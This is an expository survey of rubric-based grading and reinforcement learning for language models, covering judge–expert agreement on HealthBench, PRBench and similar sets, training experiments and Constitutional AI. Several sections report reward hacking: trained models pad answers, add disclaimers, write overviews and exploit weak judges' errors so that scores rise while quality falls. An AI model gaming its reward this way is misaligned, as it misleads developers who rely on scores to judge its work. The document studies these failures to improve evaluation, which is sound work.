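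Two other test sets cover more professions. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions about law and finance, with more than 19,000 criteria. Pairs of experts and several AI judges graded answers to 101 of the questions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,347 expert verdicts on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

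| Test set | Best AI judge reported, against experts | Experts against one another |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | macro F1 0.71 | About the same |
| PRBench | macro F1 0.80, κ 0.61 | macro F1 0.81, κ 0.59 |
| ProfBench | macro F1 0.79 | κ 0.91 |

On HealthBench and PRBench, AI judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. On ProfBench, the best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 0.79. Disagreement among the experts can't explain this, because they agreed almost perfectly. Gemini scored 0.87 in physics but 0.70 in chemistry, where most of the other strong judges scored between 0.66 and 0.70. The judges saw each answer and criterion but not the original question, which may have made them somewhat less accurate. They are also 2025 models, and later ones may do better.

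ProfBench's experts may have agreed so often because many of its criteria name a specific fact. For example, one is met if a report states that breaching a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. HealthBench's 34 general criteria leave more to the reader's judgment. ProfBench's review process may also have helped, since reviewers marked 41% of the draft criteria as needing improvement before anyone used them.

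Vague wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement between HealthBench's physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the individual case. Two physicians might agree on whether one answer meets a criterion but disagree about the next answer.

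Missing information caused some of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer might get more consistent verdicts by adding missing details to the conversation, such as whether the patient is pregnant, than by rewriting the criterion. The improvement would probably be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

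### How expert disagreement caps the score

When two physicians disagree about a case, a judge can match only one of them, so their disagreement limits how often any judge can match physicians. The reasoning used earlier for InstructGPT's annotators gives a rough estimate of this limit. If all HealthBench cases were equally difficult, a perfect judge would match an individual physician about 87% of the time. If the physicians instead agreed on every easy case and chose at random on the rest, the limit would be about 78%.

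The first of these limits is well above the physicians' 78% agreement with each other, because a perfect judge adds no mistakes of its own. A judge could therefore score higher than the rate at which experts agree, which developers sometimes treat as the maximum.

Judges with equal agreement rates can also make different kinds of error. Physicians' occasional slips largely average out, but an AI judge that misunderstands "adequate warning" will misapply that rubric item every time. For training, a judge that agrees with physicians 78% of the time could therefore be worse than a group of physicians who agree with one another at the same rate.

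Newer judges still have this problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave HealthBench cases to a panel of five judges, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The panel's majority verdict had a macro F1 between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on how they worded the criteria and instructions. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.71, because the sample of cases was different and the newer models ran with little or no reasoning.

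Han and Kim wanted to know whether disagreements between AI judges could reveal unclear criteria. They had a language model rewrite the criteria the judges disagreed on most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another noticeably more, but their agreement with human experts did not improve. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. The model that rewrote the criteria saw the judges' reasons but not the experts' verdicts, so it could settle on one reading of an ambiguous phrase without knowing which reading the experts had in mind.

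### What the wording of an item leaves out

Experts seem to agree more readily on what belongs in a rubric than on whether an answer satisfies it. In PRBench, a second expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when two experts applied the criteria, their agreement was only κ = 0.59. The Japanese physicians agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a criterion needed changes and 75.6% on whether an answer met it. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because nearly all the criteria were acceptable and reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Still, the regress of rules predicts a difference in this direction.

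AI judges do best when a rubric item describes something visible in the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that they do worse, and all err in the same direction, when the meaning of a score depends on something the raters knew from elsewhere. For example, a teacher scoring an English learner's essay may compare it with the many others she has read, while an AI judge may take "good control of grammar" literally and give the same essay a lower score. The paper does not separate this explanation from others, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks.

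*Autorubric* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied 27 yes-or-no criteria to students' written answers on a chemistry exam. Gemini matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts with the rubric alone, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In earlier research, a much smaller language model trained on the graders' verdicts had matched 86.8%. The graders' verdicts evidently contained information that Gemini did not get from the rubric. That information may have included sound judgment about chemistry, such as which loose phrasings still show that a student understands, and habits of these particular graders that a better rubric would correct.

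Rubric authors also leave out what everyone around them knows. An American physician who writes "tells the patient to call 911" is unlikely to add "in the United States". Hisada and colleagues compared their Japanese rubrics with a plain machine translation of the originals. On the criteria they had changed, the judge's verdicts differed between the two versions 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated the same grading. Yet the ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would probably have thought the translated rubrics were fine.

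### Agreement on which answer is better

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare whole pieces of work in their own fields, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The tasks came from people with an average of 14 years' experience, and a single comparison took an expert more than an hour. The researchers also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement.

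The automated grader agreed with experts most often on work by weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. It was less reliable on work by the strongest OpenAI models, which belong to the same family as the grader. Developers need a judge mainly to distinguish between good answers from a recent model, where this grader was weakest. GDPval also left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, on which the grader might trail the experts by more than the five points measured here.

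*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later found that a newer judge from Google agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences. The same judges chose between the answers without a rubric, after writing their own rubric, and with a rubric written by people. The people writing it saw only the question, so they couldn't tailor the rubric to the answers. For a question about a walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, they might require rest breaks, which the question didn't mention.

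AI judges given a human-written rubric were 27 percentage points more accurate than AI judges that wrote their own. This is strong evidence that a short rubric, usually four to six items, can convey judgment that an AI judge doesn't supply for itself. The people who wrote the rubrics hadn't made the original choices, so the rubrics conveyed standards that both groups shared.

The size of the gain is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long or looked more professional. Standard judges without a rubric picked the right answer only 40% to 47% of the time, worse than guessing. A rubric would presumably help less with ordinary pairs.

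In an experiment in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers did much worse with rubrics than when they compared two pieces of work directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored this work with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task or chose the better of two pieces.

| | Scoring with a rubric | Choosing the better piece |
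|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-quality work came out ahead | 54% | 67% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer, because pooling about 50 comparisons per task turned a moderate advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. All eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested also did better when comparing than when scoring with a rubric.

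But the lawyers may have partly been choosing the longer document. The better work was usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up in which it was usually shorter. They estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work. This needn't be a bias, because treating exceptions carefully takes space.

The way Yang and colleagues created the three levels also weakens the case against written criteria. They instructed Claude to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. Those instructions are a short set of written criteria, and they were enough to produce differences that lawyers could see. The task rubrics mostly measured other things. When work of different quality was compared on individual rubric items, the scores were the same about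 three-quarters of the time. A rubric with items for depth and precision might have ranked the three levels much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against these 30 rubrics than against rubrics in general.

### Passing every item with a bad answer

Software is a useful comparison because tests can run without a judge, and a project's maintainers regularly decide which changes to accept. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts at 18 open-source tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. In a 2026 METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Common faults included poor code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Maintainers can explain many of their objections, so much of this gap comes from criteria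 missing from the tests, not from tacit knowledge. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to close this gap by writing maintainers' standards into the grader.

IFEval, an older test of whether models follow instructions, is an extreme case. It uses software to check rules such as word limits and forbidden characters. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model can pass with nonsense if it avoids commas and the letter "c". The software's verdict on each item is still completely accurate, and any expert would agree with it.

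Medical rubrics have the same weakness, and there it is more dangerous. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar test sets, and had another model, which had not seen the rubric, insert one error into each. One altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose. The rubric scores often stayed exactly the same after an error was inserted. But when twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, they judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

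The AI judge may have made no mistake in these cases. If the rubric requires an answer to name the right drug, explain its side effects and recommend a follow-up visit, the answer with the huge dose satisfies all three items. A physician scoring item by item would give it the same score. She would probably also notice the dose and reject the answer, but measuring agreement on the items would not capture this.

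More specific rubrics were better at distinguishing correct answers from false ones. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers and measured how often the correct one scored higher, counting a tie as half. With detailed rubrics, the figure for the hardest pairs was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Removing the items that checked particular facts lowered it to 0.66 and raised the share of tied scores from 4% to 39%. Adding items for known types of error also improved detection, but someone had to anticipate those errors, and the new items also flagged some of the original answers.

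Most rubric items are presence-based, which means an answer satisfies them by containing something. An absence-based item, which an answer satisfies by avoiding a fault, can cover errors that nobody has foreseen. "Contains no dangerous advice" would apply to the hundredfold dose without mentioning doses. Whether the judge caught the error would then depend on its own medical knowledge.

Testing a rubric's items one at a time won't reveal which criteria are missing. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) therefore treats missing criteria as a fault of the whole rubric, separate from faults in a single item, such as vague wording. Another whole-rubric fault it identifies is that a model can exploit the rubric to get a high score without giving a better answer.

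### Answers optimized against the judge

Some of the agreement between AI judges and experts is built in when the criteria are written. Mehta and colleagues describe how criterion writers at the data company Surge AI do this. The writer grades a sample answer by hand, checks whether the AI judge gives the same verdict, and rewrites the criterion if its wording caused a disagreement. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely.

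This is a sensible way to write a rubric, but it tests each criterion on only a few answers. Training produces many thousands more and favours the ones that score highest. Suppose a judge wrongly credits an item in 2% of ordinary answers, perhaps because they open with a confident sentence, and is right about the other 98%. If the model writes 16 answers to each question, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of them benefits from the mistake. When the item is hard to satisfy honestly, that answer may well get the highest score in its group, and training will make confident openings more common. After many rounds, most answers might have one. The judge would then be wrong about this item much of the time, although its accuracy on the original answers would still be 98%.

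A judge may be especially unreliable when it grades its own work, as it does in DeepSeek's method. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers even when the criteria were objective. The bias was considerably smaller with rubrics than when judges chose between two answers, which counts in favour of written criteria.

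Agreement can remain high during training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 100 answers from ten points in a training run, between steps 20 and 200. The judge that had supplied the training signal agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a κ of 0.76. This is encouraging, although the annotators were two of the researchers and a longer run might have exposed more of the judge's mistakes. The annotators also checked only the rubric items. If the model had learned to pad its answers with useless detail, they could have agreed with the judge on every item without recording that the answers had become worse.

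## What happens when models are trained on rubrics

The most direct way to test a rubric and its AI judge is to train a model on their scores, then examine the model's answers by other means. Several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small models.

### Gains over direct ratings

Gunjal and colleagues compared training on their medical and science rubrics with a simpler method, in which the same AI judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains came from the version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating.

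In a further experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw when rating an answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

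A reference answer helped the judge about as much as a rubric written without one, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped more than either. The judge never saw the reference answer in that last case, so the rubric must have conveyed part of what was good about it. The physicians' own rubrics did slightly worse. Having a good answer to work from seems to have mattered more than the rubric author's expertise.

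However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored answers in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's scoring mistakes would have done well on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because each question has one correct option.

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 tasks, such as drawing up a schedule that meets many conditions, each with 10 to 40 rubric items written by experts. On similar new tasks, the share of items it satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times its size, without this training, satisfied 73.9%. The small model also improved on two tests by other organizations. In one of them, which uses long conversations, its success rate at following earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

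These gains are large, but they come from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model on machine-written rubrics for the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the experts contributed. The tasks also suit rubrics unusually well, because a schedule that meets all 20 of its conditions is a good one. In contrast, a reply to a frightened patient may contain 20 recommended pieces of advice and still be bad.

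### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares written criteria with learned preferences. A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, it looked at several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. The same model then used the checklists to score pairs of answers from a smaller model, which the researchers trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They repeated the training with two leading reward models choosing the better answer, and with the large model choosing without a checklist.

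| Test | Before training | AI judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (detailed instructions) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

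Only the checklists improved the model on all four of these tests and on a fifth, IFEval. But the Skywork reward model did better than the checklists on both tests of general requests, and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result. The checklists did best on tests that count how many stated requirements an answer meets, which is close to what the checklists measured. The reward models were also better at predicting which answer people prefer, especially where safety was involved. Neither reward model had learned from specialists in one field, so the experiment can't show how a medical rubric would compare with a reward model trained on physicians' choices.

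The checklists helped the judge, though. Without one, it gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and to a string of nonsense in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the nonsense 0.

In early runs, some models started writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist. It asked for a direct answer, without excessive or off-topic information, in a style that suited the request.

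### Training on a weak judge's mistakes

The overviews are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score while the quality the score should measure stays flat or falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit an answer for rubric items it doesn't satisfy, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies every item correctly.

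To measure the judge's mistakes, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics. The judge, a single AI model, supplied the training scores. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the model's current answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training. When compared with human experts' verdicts, the panel members' verdicts had a macro F1 of about 0.80, within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and PRBench.

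Mahmoud and colleagues ran the experiment with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. They then tracked what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

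An item is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous check. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted items and the whole panel rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Some of the rise in this share could be arithmetic, because a judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvements become rare. But random mistakes at a constant rate would not make the weak judge's scores keep rising after the panel's had levelled off.

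The results were similar on an outside test of 1,000 HealthBench questions. The model trained with the weak judge improved its score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Both sometimes gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part item, for example by recommending a test without explaining why. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the one the item named. Rewording the items, for instance by splitting the two-part ones, could reduce some of these mistakes.

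A developer could also stop training before the panel's scores start to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less likely the model was to write a rubric-guided answer when it couldn't see the rubric than when it could. This gap narrowed while the scores rose and stopped narrowing at about the time they peaked. Measuring it doesn't require a panel of expensive judges.

### Higher scores for worse answers

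Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. They showed the three panel models pairs of answers to 500 questions, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

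Without the rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 in several respects.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics rewarded. Presence-based items had 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based items had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

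Factual correctness declined partly because answers grew longer. As answers satisfied more presence-based items, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims didn't rise. The panel's scale counted errors, so an answer with four false claims out of forty scored lower than one with one out of ten. Counting errors seems reasonable for medical advice, since the true claims do little to help a patient who acts on a false one.

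A worse answer can win even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. Answer A says to take the baby to an emergency department now, because a fever at this age can be the only sign of a serious infection. Answer B is ten paragraphs long. It explains thermometers, feeding and the causes of fever, gives a dose for ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby this young, and mentions emergency care in the last paragraph.

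| Rubric item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek emergency care | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why fever is dangerous at this age | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature accurately | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises continuing to feed the baby | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions common causes of fever | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
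| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 5.0. Answer A scores 2.6 / 5.0, or 0.52, and answer B scores 4.3 / 5.0, or 0.86. Each item is sensible on its own and could have been written by a physician. But the items about feeding and thermometers together outweigh the explanation of the danger. The rubric also doesn't penalize B for leaving the urgent advice until last, and its author thought of aspirin but not ibuprofen.

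More warnings of the same kind may not help much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall items from their machine-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a useful pitfall item has to anticipate the mistakes a model will make, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

Nearly half the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used was on specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, so the rubrics were partly answer keys. The untrained model's medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubrics. When the model couldn't see the rubric, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The model could follow criteria it was given fairly well, but it had much more trouble learning from thousands of rubrics what a good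 answer to a new question should contain.

### What the rubrics lost

The judges who preferred the untrained model were AI models, and no physician chose between the answers. Whatever the rubrics had missed was therefore something AI models could notice, so these results don't show that physicians' judgment can't be captured in writing.

Mahmoud and colleagues also gave these judges written criteria, with short descriptions of completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and let them decide how to weigh these in an overall score. The instructions also said that a long list containing several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer, which favoured the untrained model. The experiment therefore compares a long list of specific items with a short list of general ones. The loss came from dividing a good answer into specific items and adding them up, not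 from knowledge that nobody could put into words.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports this using criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on machine-written medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the general items, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both general items that applied. One of them required that the referral not be buried in verbose text, so physicians had already described this fault in writing.

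An AI judge applied those general items and agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another. AI judges without rubrics can be much less dependable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two of them to compare science answers from before and after training. Among the pairs where it had a clear preference, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% and the other in 90%. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, which makes the medical result more credible, but a panel of physicians would be a much better check.

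Training on rubrics doesn't always have this effect. In writing, scores for appropriateness rose by 16 points, and both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that a model may integrate additional material into the text instead of appending it.

The evidence also comes mainly from machine-written rubrics and small models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same two medical models on HealthBench questions using the physicians' question-specific rubrics, in which absence-based items carried 22.5% of the weight. The panel still preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 33% of the questions where both methods produced a clear winner, compared with 70% for the machine-written rubrics. However, the trained model had not trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it could not have learned their particular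 gaps. A much more capable model might satisfy the rubric items with fewer false claims, or it might find gaps that a small model would miss.

### Adding criteria during training

If a rubric's author can't predict how a model will misbehave, they can add items after it does. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric whose only item is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer says this and explains that the milkiness comes from calcium carbonate. Another says the same but adds an irrelevant fact about acids, yet both get full marks.

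In the paper's method, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to each question. Each pair has one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. The language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new items with weights. About eight new items remain after it removes duplicates, and the judge uses them together with the original human-written rubric.

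| Training method | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written rubrics plus one general requirement | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written rubrics plus items added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The human-written rubrics seemed to improve the model a great deal on AlpacaEval, but the gain disappears after adjusting for answer length. Adding items during training produced a real but much smaller improvement. On the adjusted measure, this did hardly any better than adding the checklist study's general requirement, a short text that is the same for every question. The new items had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard and on expert-written questions.

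Comparing pairs of answers helped the model write the new items. When it looked at single answers instead, the unadjusted AlpacaEval figure was 48.1%. People similarly do better at choosing between answers than at describing a good one. But a language model made all the comparisons here. If physicians chose between the answers and the model wrote items to explain their choices, the method might pick up faults that only a physician would notice.

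A related fix focuses on the best answers. As Mahmoud and colleagues note, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that rubric scores are especially unreliable among the highest-scoring answers, and it generates new criteria by comparing answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers satisfy every item. All four get the same score, so training reinforces them equally, even if one gives much better advice. An item that distinguishes excellent answers from good ones is therefore more useful at this stage than another item that only poor answers fail. It is probably also harder to write, because experts often find the differences between very good answers hardest to explain.

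### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubrics unchanged but randomly omits some items from each one at every training step, and the judge scores answers on the rest. The judge uses the same items for all 16 answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a model gains less from a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, if the item it satisfies often doesn't count.

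GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers during training on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the trained models' answers to questions from other test sets. These are Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all items used | 31.2 | 28.2 |
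| Medicine, about half removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all items used | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, using every item and stopping at the best point would have produced a much better model than using dropout and continuing. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop. Training scores would not have helped identify the best point, since in medicine they averaged about 98 out of 100 late in training, whether or not Yang and colleagues removed items.

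Repeated items weaken the method. If three differently worded items in a rubric all cover clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar items and removing each group together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion. In the feverish baby example, no subset of the seven items includes an objection to ibuprofen.

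### Grouping criteria or scoring the whole rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* faults the way rubric items are added up more than the items themselves. Before any training, the study measured how edits to a model's answers to 300 medical questions changed their rubric scores. Naming something from the rubric without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain several points by mentioning one more rubric term, even if it left out the most important recommendation.

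Their fix sorts a rubric's items into two to five groups by stage of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group's weight counts toward the score only if the answer satisfies every item in the group. A language model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group.

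Suppose the first two items in the example about the baby form one group, worth 1.7. The items on care at home (temperature, feeding and aspirin) form a second, worth 2.3, and those on warning signs and causes form a third, worth 1.0. Answer A then earns 1.7 / 5.0, or 0.34, and answer B earns 3.3 / 5.0, or 0.66. Grouping alone leaves the worse answer ahead, because the group scores are still added together. If the second group has a failure clause against medicines unsafe for newborns, B falls to 0.20, below A's 0.34.

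In the experiment, most of the improvement came from grouping the original rubric items. The researchers also had the judge read the ungrouped rubric and give a single rating, as Gunjal and colleagues had done.

| Use of the medical rubrics in training | Physicians' general items | Question-specific items |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
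| Original items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing only how the judge combined the items recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, as did tripling the weight of critical items. This is good evidence that adding up separate items is itself harmful. But no repair came close to the untrained model's score on the physicians' general items, so how the items are combined can't be the whole explanation. The missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame may well account for much of the rest.

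Whole-rubric scoring is the simplest of these repairs because nobody has to sort or rewrite the items. It may work partly by compensating for missing criteria. A judge that gives one rating after reading the whole rubric can mark an answer down for recommending ibuprofen to a newborn, even if no item mentions it. The rating then depends more on the judge's own knowledge, and a developer can no longer see which items lowered it. In science, neither whole-rubric scoring nor grouping the original items recovered more than 3.2 points of an 11-point loss. The researchers think this is because science items often require a full derivation, which makes them harder to judge together.

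The best result on the physicians' general items came from training a model to imitate answers that scored well on rubrics, without any reinforcement learning. For each question, the model was trained on the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. It scored 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. A choice among only six answers is unlikely to turn up one that exploits gaps in the rubric, whereas reinforcement learning searches for such answers over hundreds of steps. However, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 5 points, and a larger model's fell by 12. Imitation doesn't always work so well. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert answers on HealthBench, it scored 20.4%, lower than any of the models they had trained on a judge's ratings.

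## Constitutions, and teaching by example instead of instruction

A rubric usually covers one task, but a constitution has to guide a model through requests its authors never thought of. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic to train a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Developers had typically trained a model on tens of thousands of human choices, and Bai and colleagues replaced the choices about harm with about ten written principles.

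### How a constitution trains a model

Training begins with a model that people have trained only to be helpful, so it will answer almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The training software then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When the software prompts the model to rewrite the answer, the model advises against hacking. The software repeats this critique and revision, picking a principle at random each time, and then trains the model to give the final version immediately. The rest of the training works as it does with human feedback, except that for harmful requests an AI judge, instead of a person, picks the answer that better fits a principle.

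Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. This was partly because crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so models trained on their choices often refused to discuss anything controversial. Written principles let the researchers ask for better replies than people had been choosing. The comparison somewhat favored the new model, though, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

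People still influenced the training. Their choices taught the model to be helpful, they wrote many of the harmful requests, and the researchers gave the model a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues also chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", which presumably means they rewrote some after seeing what the model did.

Even so, ten principles can't contain as much information as tens of thousands of choices. Most of the model's detailed knowledge of what is harmful must have come from its earlier training, and the principles specified when to use that knowledge.

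### One principle or twenty

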